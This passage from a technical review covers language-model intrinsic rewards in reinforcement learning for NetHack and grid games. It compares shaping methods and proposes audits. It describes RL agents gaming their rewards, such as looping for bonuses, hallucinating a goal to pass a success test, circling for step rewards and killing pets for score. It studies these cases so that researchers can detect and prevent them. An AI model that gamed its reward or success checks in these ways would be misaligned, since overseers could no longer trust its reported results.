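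Intrinsic reward for repeatedly opening and closing a door can change the best policy. Suppose the stairs are ten steps away and give a task reward of 1, the intrinsic and task rewards have equal weight, and the discount factor γ is 0.999. Opening and closing the door first delays the stairs by two steps, which reduces the discounted task reward by about 0.002 but adds almost 1.2 in intrinsic reward.

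With the weights from Motif's staircase tasks, the same delay lowers the agent's return by about 1 and the loop adds only 0.12, so the agent does better by going straight to the stairs. But if the stairs are more than about 2,100 steps away, discounting makes the loop worthwhile again. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns more generally that intrinsic rewards may not be potential-based and may therefore change the best policy.

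A potential needs to reflect something that lasts, such as the hero's dungeon level or whether a door is still open. The output of Motif's reward model resembles a value function and could serve as the potential, but it depends on messages that usually disappear quickly. The agent would gain about 1.2 when "The door opens." appeared and lose it when the message disappeared.

### Taking the bonus back later

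Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, introduced a method called PBIM that converts an existing intrinsic reward into a safe form. The agent receives the reward as usual until the last step, T, when it loses everything it has collected:

final reward = −Σ r_int(n) / γ^(T−n)

The sum covers all earlier steps n. Dividing by the power of γ offsets discounting, so the intrinsic rewards of every episode add up to zero. The method requires that a reward not depend on the agent's later actions, and Motif's reward meets this condition.

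The bonus can still guide learning because an agent links an action to the reward right after it much sooner than to a penalty at the end. The bonus therefore helps only until the agent learns that it is worth nothing overall.

Forbes and colleagues tested PBIM in DoorKey, a small grid where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal that gives a reward of 1. The intrinsic reward was α/n on the nth visit to a position within an episode, which closely resembles Motif's count. An agent about to reach the goal loses 1 − γ by waiting one step. With γ at 0.995 and α at 0.025, the agent loses 0.005 by waiting but gains 0.0125 on the second visit, so waiting increases its return. This continues until the fifth visit, when the bonus has fallen to 0.005 and only offsets the loss.

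They also tried taking back each reward after a fixed number of steps, a version of a broader method called GRM. The table gives their results for these values of γ and α.

| Intrinsic reward | Training steps needed | Steps to the goal after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Did not learn | – |
| Plain count bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Taken back at the end | Did not learn | – |
| Taken back at the end, average subtracted | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
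| Taken back after 10 steps, average subtracted | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Taken back after 1 step, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

Subtracting the average reward helps because the penalty at the end of an episode would otherwise be very large, and the agent would first learn that every place it reaches late, including the goal, is bad. The results appear to come from a single training run per method, spread over 16 parallel processes, so small differences in the table mean little.

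The method failed in a longer game. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied PBIM to the RND bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the agents never earned any task reward. They failed because of the division by γ. With γ at 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 500-step episode leads to a penalty of about 151 at the end. In a 5,000-step episode, the penalty exceeds 10²¹. Taking the reward back after one step avoided these huge penalties, but the agents still did significantly worse than with plain RND. Motif would probably have the same problem, since NetHack episodes can also last thousands of steps.

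### Correcting only the harmful part

Forbes and colleagues therefore developed ADOPS, which changes the intrinsic reward only when it would reverse a choice that the task reward favours. The agent learns separate value estimates for its task and intrinsic rewards. For each action, let A_task be the extra task return it should bring compared with the agent's usual behaviour, and let A_int be the extra intrinsic return. ADOPS adds a correction c to the reward:

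c = min(0, −A_task − A_int − ε) if A_task < 0

c = max(0, −A_task − A_int) otherwise

Here ε is a very small positive number. Suppose a detour would lose 2 units of task return and gain 5 of intrinsic return. The correction is −3 − ε, which leaves the detour slightly worse than the agent's usual behaviour. If the detour gained only 1 unit of intrinsic return, it would already be worse than the usual behaviour, so the correction would be zero. The second line raises the reward when the intrinsic part would discourage an action that is good for the task.

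The value estimates are poor at first, so Forbes and colleagues also tried phasing in the correction during training. Over 20 runs in *Montezuma's Revenge*, this version scored higher than plain RND (p = 0.038). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the method has an advantage in long games because the intrinsic return can still depend on the agent's actions, but it cites the same experiment.

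The proof assumes accurate value estimates. An agent that has never found the Oracle has no useful estimate of which actions lead there, so ADOPS would have little basis for its corrections until the first success.

### Limiting the bonus with a constraint

Chen and colleagues treat the problem as one of constrained optimisation. Their method, EIPO, maximises the sum of both rewards on the condition that the agent earns as much task reward as the best agent trained on the task alone. Nobody knows how much that is, so EIPO trains two policies with a partly shared network. One maximises only the task reward, and the other maximises

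(1 + λ) · r_task + r_int.

EIPO adjusts λ during training by comparing the task returns of the two policies:

λ ← λ − η · (J_task(combined) − J_task(task only))

The step size η controls how quickly λ changes. With η at 0.1, if the combined policy averages 40 points and the task-only policy averages 50, λ rises by 1 and the task reward counts for more. If the combined policy scores higher, λ falls and the bonus counts for more.

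Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with the RND bonus on 61 Atari games, using at least five seeds per game. They estimated that plain RND had a 0.49 probability of beating training on the task reward alone, while EIPO had a 0.65 probability. In the games where RND already helped, EIPO's average score was about the same as that of RND with normalised task rewards (436 and 427, with very wide margins of error). Most of EIPO's advantage therefore seems to come from games where a novelty bonus does harm. Its gains were less consistent when it used another prediction-error bonus.

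The constraint has no effect while both policies earn zero task reward, because the difference between their task rewards is also zero. On NetHack's hardest tasks, the intrinsic reward would therefore keep influencing the agent until the first success. Until then, the agent could explore, but it could also keep repeating whatever earns intrinsic reward.

### Shaping over what the agent has learned

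In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell raise a different objection to PBIM, that taking back the whole bonus when an episode ends treats the agent's discoveries as worthless from then on, even though the agent can use them in later episodes. They define the potential over the agent's entire history, so the potential can measure what the agent has learned as well as where it is.

For ordinary reinforcement learning, they prove that such a reward becomes harmless if the potential never decreases and has an upper limit. The sum over one episode again telescopes, leaving the potential at the end, which the agent can influence. But because the potential is bounded and never falls, it must eventually almost stop rising, and after that no policy can gain more than a tiny amount from the shaping.

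They tested this idea in Mountain Car, where a car in a valley must first drive up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. The task reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the goal. Each method had ten runs:

- With a direct reward for distance from the bottom of the valley, the agent learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward.
- With the current distance as an ordinary potential, the agent did not exploit the reward, but it learned no faster. This may be because it lost reward whenever the car rolled back.
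- With a smoothed record of the greatest distance reached during training as the potential, the agent learned to reach the goal sooner and did not exploit the reward.

A similar potential for NetHack could count the different helpful messages that the agent has ever seen. This count could never fall, and it would have a limit if the set of messages were finite. But the agent would get a reward only for the first door it ever opened, perhaps long before it had learned to open doors reliably. Lidayan and colleagues had a similar problem because the car sometimes set a new record by chance, so they smoothed the record. Motif's counts restart in every episode, which lets the agent practise but breaks the condition in the proof.

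### Removing the bonus before training ends

Another approach is to reduce the intrinsic weight to zero during training, so that the agent finishes with only the task reward. This restores the original goal, but the agent's performance may still depend on the bonus. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Forbes and colleagues steadily reduced the RND bonus to zero by halfway through training. The agents did well early on, but got rapidly worse as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

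Chen and colleagues found that fading the intrinsic bonus over training worked better than keeping it constant across 61 Atari games. EIPO had a 0.59 probability of beating fading. This may be partly because a fixed schedule cannot respond to the game. In *Carnival*, EIPO gave the bonus more influence near the end of training, and the score jumped.

A stricter version uses the intrinsic reward only in pretraining. The agent then trains on the task reward alone, so the intrinsic reward cannot change which policy is best. The difficulty is carrying the skills over. In Crafter, ELLM's agents forgot much of their pretraining during fine-tuning.

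Potential-based shaping cannot replace the intrinsic reward in the first phase. Without a task reward, every policy would have the same return from a given start, so training would not favor any of them.

### What researchers have tried with language models

Most methods that take rewards from language models use the simplest remedies. Motif, ONI and DLLM combine the intrinsic and task rewards with fixed weights. ELLM and SENSEI train with the intrinsic reward first and for the task afterwards. DLLM also uses a form of fading, because it reduces the reward for each suggested goal as the goal becomes familiar.

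The experiments with PBIM, GRM, ADOPS and EIPO used visit counts or prediction-error bonuses such as RND. Lidayan and colleagues used hand-designed potentials. These methods could in principle take a language model's reward as input, but their results do not show how well that would work. RND's bonus shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with the game, whereas Motif's reward for opening a door is the same at the start of every episode.

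Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025), in *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, combined a language model's judgment with a novelty bonus and the task reward:

r_total = r_task + β₁ · r_novelty + β₂ · r_LLM

A network compresses what the agent sees into a short code, and the novelty term is larger when that code is unusual. For the last term, the program prompts LLaMA 3.2 with the agent's mission and the objects in view, and requests a score from 0 to 10 for how much the new state helps. It stores the answers to avoid repeating queries.

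Quadros and colleagues tested this system in DoorKey with three runs per method. They report that the combination significantly outperformed either part alone, but the individual runs provide little evidence that it beats novelty alone. With novelty alone, one run averaged above 0.6, one reached 0.2 to 0.4 and one stayed near zero. With both terms, two runs reached 0.3 to 0.5 and one stayed below 0.2. The best single run used no language model, and three runs are too few to compare methods whose results vary this much.

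The sum also does not prevent stalling, because the agent can collect the stored score again each time it returns to the same view. If β₂ is 0.001 and the view of a key scores 8, looking at the key for all 896 steps of an episode would earn about 7.2 before discounting, while the task reward is at most 1.

In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using a penalty instead of a bonus. Their agent, a language model, loses a fixed amount of reward whenever an observation repeats within an episode. The intrinsic reward is never positive, so the agent cannot gain any by going in circles. The penalty can still change the best policy, for instance by making a long route through new rooms score higher than a short one through familiar rooms.

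### Why shaping cannot repair a faulty task reward

All these methods define success by the task reward. They can help when an added reward draws the agent away from the task, as in CoastRunners, but not when an exploit earns the task reward itself, as with the hallucinated Oracle.

In the earlier comparison, one policy finds the real Oracle in 2 percent of episodes and the other hallucinates it in 30 percent. Potential-based shaping might lower their average returns from 1 and 15 to −1 and 13, but the hallucinating policy would still be ahead by 14.

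Some of the other methods could strengthen the exploit. Fading out the intrinsic reward would leave the agent with only the faulty task reward. EIPO would give the task reward more weight if the combined policy earned less of it than the task-only policy. ADOPS could compensate the hallucinating agent for the intrinsic reward it gives up by sparing the monster beside it, because sparing the monster leads to task reward. The direct remedy is still a stricter success test, as in oracle-sober.

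A task reward can measure exactly what its designer chose and still leave out something people care about. For example, the NetHack score gives agents points for killing their pets, so a method that restored the best policy for the score would also restore that incentive.

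## Testing whether the language model helped and whether the agent is gaming its reward

An agent may achieve a high success rate because of a part of the system other than the language model, such as the captions or the episodic count. It may also succeed without doing what people intended. Control experiments can show whether the language model caused the gain, but checking whether the agent behaved as intended requires looking closely at what it does.

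### Replacing the language model's judgment

Motif's gains could come from its captions, episodic count or threshold rather than from Llama 2's preferences. To test whether the preferences mattered, Klissarov and colleagues trained agents with every message's value set to 1, so the first "It's solid stone." in an episode earned as much as the first "You descend the stairs."

They ran this control on the score, the level-4 staircase and the oracle task, with and without the task reward, and it was not competitive with Motif on any of them. Motif's results therefore depend on which messages the agent is rewarded for, not just on collecting varied ones.

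The control does not show that a language model has to choose the messages, since a person who knows NetHack could write a list of good ones in an afternoon. Setting every value to 1 also changes how much reward the agent collects, because Motif gives nothing for half of the messages. A stricter control would shuffle Motif's values at random among the messages, which would keep the mix of large, small and zero rewards but remove their connection to the messages' content.

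### Tuned novelty bonuses

A comparison with a novelty bonus is fair only if the bonus has a good weight. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the RND bonus on DoorKey, the grid with a key, a door and a goal. On a 5-by-5 version, agents succeeded about 15 percent of the time at a weight of 0.1 and 100 percent of the time at 0.01. On the 8-by-8 version, none of the three weights the researchers tried raised success above 1 percent.

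Besides tuning RND, Klissarov and colleagues tried twelve combinations of settings for each of two newer bonuses, NovelD and E3B. NovelD combines a measure like RND's with an episodic count. E3B learns which features of the screen depend on the agent's actions and rewards unusual values of those features. On the score task, no bonus significantly improved on the task reward alone.

So a general preference for novelty probably doesn't explain Motif's lead. But these bonuses don't specifically reward the game's messages, so they can't distinguish the benefit of Llama 2's judgment from the benefit of having captions. The control with equal values is a better test of this because its agents get reward for the same messages.

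### A reward from word similarity

Zheng and colleagues compared ONI with ELLM-BoW (for "bag of words"), a reward that uses no language model. It represents each word in a caption as a list of numbers, called a word vector, and adds the vectors up. It does the same for a fixed goal text. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two sums, divided by the cube of the episodic count. For the standard tasks, the goal text was the sentence from Motif's prompt about maximising the score by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs. The message "You kill the newt!" shares a topic with that sentence, so it should earn more than a message about solid stone.

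This simple reward matched or came close to Motif and ONI on the standard tasks, which weakens the claim that a language model's judgment is needed there. Together with the equal-value control, the result suggests that rewarding the right kind of message helps an agent in early NetHack, and that word association is enough to identify those messages. However, the two controls come from different experiments. Zheng and colleagues used a version of the game with extra actions, such as drinking potions and casting spells, and did not test equal values in it.

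In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained each agent, without a task reward, either to collect gold but not kill monsters or to kill monsters but not collect gold. The two ELLM-BoW agents collected nearly the same amount of gold and killed nearly the same number of monsters, whereas the two ONI agents each favoured their own goal.

The failure comes from adding word vectors together, which ignores word order. "Collect gold but do not kill monsters" and "kill monsters but do not collect gold" contain the same seven words, so they have the same sum and would produce the same reward. The texts in the experiment were longer and their wording differed slightly, but both mentioned gold, combat, killing monsters and going down the dungeon. A word such as "never" only adds one more vector to the sum and cannot turn a preference into an aversion.

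Word association therefore cannot account for ONI's ability to follow opposite instructions. Two details weaken the comparison as evidence for the language model:

- ONI had help from its relabelled examples, one of which said outright that killing a goblin was unhelpful for the gold goal. ELLM-BoW received only the goal text. A hand-written rule that rewards the word "gold" and ignores the word "kill" would also have separated the two goals.
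- ELLM-BoW is a much reduced version of ELLM. It has one fixed goal instead of fresh suggestions, and it lacks the sentence embeddings of the original. Zheng and colleagues tried such embeddings, but training slowed from 28,000 to 1,400 game steps per second even when they stored and reused the results.

Sentence embeddings account for word order and might have done better. But the similarity model that Huang and colleagues tested still gave high scores after they added "do not" to the instruction, so negation may be a problem for similarity rewards in general.

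### What captions, counts and simplified games contribute

NetHack's captions are the game's own messages, and most screens have none because the programmers decided which events deserve one. A method that rewards these messages therefore relies on human judgment before any language model reads them. In Crafter, the researchers chose which events to describe when they wrote the caption template.

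Adding written descriptions of game events does not always help. Wang and colleagues had a language model write reward functions for small grid games, with and without these descriptions in the prompt and the game's data. Results on the 8-by-8 DoorKey grid were about the same either way. On KeyCorridor, a task with a locked room, success was 86.8 percent without the descriptions and 55.2 percent with them. Each figure comes from five runs with separately generated reward functions, so chance may explain much of the difference.

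Motif and ELLM-BoW both fail without the episodic count, but the control with equal values suggests that the count does little by itself. Researchers who add a count to their own method but not to a competing one risk crediting the language model with the effect of the count.

Changes to a game can also give the language model a larger role. Du and colleagues added useless actions to Crafter, and Zhang and colleagues added boring tasks. Both changes created more options that the language model could use common sense to rule out.

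The amount of training also matters. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) used PPO to train an agent from scratch, without a language model, on Craftax, a larger and harder game based on Crafter. After 20 billion steps, the agent earned 71 percent of the maximum possible reward, made armour, cast fireballs and fought its way down to the sixth dungeon level. ELLM's pretraining in Crafter lasted 5 million steps, 4,000 times fewer. Where game steps take little compute, a language model's reward may mainly help the agent learn in fewer steps what it could have learned anyway. Training the comparison agents for much longer would show whether they catch up.

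### An audit of the trained agent

Even perfect controls would not reveal an agent that games its reward, because they measure success with the same test the agent may have learned to exploit. The checks below start with the easiest to run. The first three need only the reward model and some recorded play, while the last two need new training runs.

| Step | A fault it can reveal | A fault it can miss |
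|---|---|---|
| 1. Rank the messages by reward and read both ends of the list | A high reward for attacking the pet | Middling messages that together pay more than the best ones |
| 2. Measure behaviour that the reward does not pay for | An agent that "finds" the Oracle without leaving the first level | Damage that nobody thought to measure |
| 3. Watch successful episodes | A hallucinated goal | A shortcut that the agent uses only occasionally |
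| 4. Tighten the success test and retrain | Success that depended on a loophole | Another loophole in the new test |
| 5. Repeat with a reworded prompt and new seeds | A result that depends on one wording | An error common to every wording, such as a preference for long messages |

Klissarov and colleagues ranked messages held out from the reward model's training. The ranking shows how the model scores each message, but not how much reward the agent collects from it. For example, if a message with a reward of 1.2 appears once in an episode, and reports of found gold appear with 20 different amounts at 0.4 each, the agent gets 1.2 from the first message and 8 from the gold reports. Similarly, ELLM's senseless goals made up a larger share of the rewards than of the suggestions. It is therefore worth recording every reward the trained agent receives and totaling them by message type. The totals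 should include the blank message, because the agent sees it more often than any other.

Useful measures of other behaviour in NetHack include the deepest level reached, the number of turns survived, the hero's condition at the moment of success and what happened to the pet. Researchers should choose these measures before training, so that they don't pick the favourable ones afterwards. They should also report them for each run, because an average, such as Motif's figure for pet deaths, can hide large differences between runs.

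This step also catches a reward that is unaffected by its instructions. Zheng and colleagues found ELLM-BoW's failure by measuring both gold and kills for both agents. If they had measured only gold for the gold goal and only kills for the combat goal, ELLM-BoW might have looked successful at both.

Watching a handful of recordings of successful episodes is enough to notice a shortcut that produces nearly every success, as on the oracle task. Rarer shortcuts need a larger sample. If 5 percent of successes involve a particular trick, 20 randomly chosen recordings will contain no example of it about 36 percent of the time, and it takes 59 recordings to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A language model could read many more episodes than a person, but it also makes mistakes, as LMA3's judge did.

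It helps to apply the stricter test to the old agent's recordings before retraining, to see what share of its successes were genuine. Retraining then shows whether an agent can learn the intended task once the loophole is closed. An agent could fail on every re-scored recording and still learn the stricter task, which would mean that the loophole was just the easier route. This was probably the case with Motif's agents, which also learned oracle-sober, the version that excludes hallucinating heroes.

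**Repeating the work.** Results can vary because of the reward or because of the training. If J is the final performance and f the reward function, the total variance has two parts:

Var(J) = Var_f(E[J | f]) + E_f(Var[J | f])

Results can vary between reward functions and between training runs with the same function. Wang and colleagues estimated both kinds of variation on the 8-by-8 DoorKey grid. The standard deviation was 47.5 percentage points between reward functions and 0.3 between training runs. When they trained five agents on each of five functions, the choice of function accounted for 96 percent of the variance, with an uncertainty range of 66 to 100 percent.

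In that experiment, a language model wrote each reward function as a single piece of code, so one mistake could ruin it. Motif learns from half a million separate labels, so its reward models probably differ less from one another. Still, training more agents on a single reward model doesn't show how much results vary between reward models. ONI is better suited to measuring this because every run collects its own labels and fits its own reward, although all runs share one prompt. At ONI's speed, five runs for each of two prompts would take about 200 hours on one training GPU, plus the machines for the language model.

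### Automated diagnosis

Wang and colleagues automated a small part of such an audit. In their system, a language model writes a reward function in code, and an agent trains on it for a trial run of 500 episodes. Simple rules then look for faults, and the language model revises the function in up to three rounds. The main rules are:

- If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20 percent, the agent may be collecting added reward without completing the task.
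- If the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10 percent, the added reward may be too weak to guide the agent.

A third rule looks for stalled progress, but it needs more than 1,000 episodes and so never applied in the standard trials.

One generated function for DoorKey gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5 percent of the time, the pattern the first rule describes. Compared with functions written in one attempt, the whole procedure raised success from 58.3 to 97.6 percent on the 8-by-8 grid and from 31.2 to 86.7 percent on KeyCorridor.

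Further experiments suggest that the diagnosis accounts for only part of the improvement. The table gives success rates over about ten runs for different kinds of feedback to the language model.

| Feedback | DoorKey, 8 by 8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, with a general list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, with the diagnosis of this particular function | 97.6% | 86.7% |

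The general list accounts for most of the improvement and requires no diagnosis. The remaining gaps between the last two rows were too uncertain to show that the diagnosis helped. Wang and colleagues also ran a stricter comparison, in which the one-attempt version received the same warnings and a full description of the game. They tested three language models on two tasks, and none of the six differences remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

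The first rule also raised false alarms. In a small test with three runs per condition, removing it increased success on KeyCorridor from 71 to 100 percent, apparently because unnecessary warnings had led the language model to damage working functions. On simulated running tasks, which have no clear measure of success, the rules were systematically wrong.

With a reward like Motif's, an agent that explores well but has not yet found the Oracle has a high intrinsic reward and no successes, so the first rule would flag it just when the intrinsic reward is most useful. The rule would correctly flag SENSEI's agent, which hovered beside the chest. It would miss the agent that hallucinated the Oracle, because the rule relies on the success test, which that agent passed. An automatic check can catch an intrinsic reward that competes with the task, but it needs some independent measure, such as dungeon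 depth, to catch a faulty task reward.

### How much of NetHack these agents see

None of the standard tasks requires an agent to go below the ninth of NetHack's more than 50 levels, and Zheng and colleagues note that their agents encounter only a small fraction of the possible messages. The experiments therefore provide evidence about how well a language model judges doors, newts and small amounts of gold, but little about how well it judges the rare items and risky trade-offs that winning depends on.

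In 2023, Klissarov and colleagues also tried having a language model choose the agent's actions, but that agent made no progress. They said that much more work on the prompt might have changed this, but the appeal of their method, Motif, was that it did not require such work.

Newer models do better, especially if they don't have to choose every key press. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* tested 14 language models on NetHack without training them on the game. In one condition the model selected individual actions. In another it selected from 78 skills that people had written in Python, such as exploring a level, fighting or leaving a shop, and in a third it could use both. Progress was estimated with a measure from *BALROG*, based on the highest dungeon level and experience level reached.

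| What the model selects | Progress | Deepest dungeon level | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual actions | 0.69% | 1.19 | $4.35 |
| Skills or actions | 1.88% | 2.79 | $1.36 |
| Skills | 1.98% | 2.88 | $0.59 |

These are averages over all 14 models, many of them small. GPT-5, the strongest, reached level 4 in 84 percent of its 32 episodes with skills and in 3 percent with individual actions. It entered the Gnomish Mines in 47 percent of episodes with skills, almost the same as MaestroMotif's 46 percent. With so few episodes, the true rate could be from about 30 to 65 percent, and the rules for the two experiments differed. But the similarity suggests that hand-written skills can do much of what MaestroMotif's skills had to learn to do through reward.

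Kenny (2026) reports in *An LLM Beat NetHack* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed NetHack on September 21, 2026, on its third attempt and after 37,140 turns. Kenny believes this is the first recorded win by a language model agent. The model played through a text terminal on a public server as a dwarven Valkyrie, one of the strongest starting characters.

In January, Kenny had built software by hand to present the game to language models and watched them struggle. This time the model wrote that software itself, including helper programs for tedious parts of the game and files for its notes. It could also consult reference material, including NetHack's source code. The win does not show how often the model would succeed with other characters or without these aids.

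Benchmark scores can understate what current models can do with aids such as longer memory and tools. An archived copy of the BALROG leaderboard describes language models as struggling with NetHack. *PRO-LONG* (2026), which tests agents with a programmable memory, reports that the benchmark's official agent sees only the last 16 observations and has no tools. A game of 37,140 turns is hard to manage with so little memory.

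Language models that play NetHack directly have far outperformed agents trained with intrinsic rewards. Klissarov and colleagues were right that the language models of 2023 could judge events in the game better than they could play it, but this is no longer a reason to expect that a language model cannot play. Motif still has a computational advantage after training, because its agent needs only a small network to choose its actions, whereas a language model that plays directly must be run for every decision.

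Results in Crafter are harder to compare because researchers use different measures. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, BALROG scores a language model by the percentage of milestones it achieves. Hafner's score is the geometric mean of the success rates, with 1 added to each percentage before taking the mean and subtracted from the result. An agent that always unlocked the same 11 of the 22 achievements and no others would score 50 percent on the first measure and about 9 percent on the second. A language model's BALROG score in Crafter therefore cannot be compared directly with the 38.1 percent that DLLM reached on Hafner's scale.
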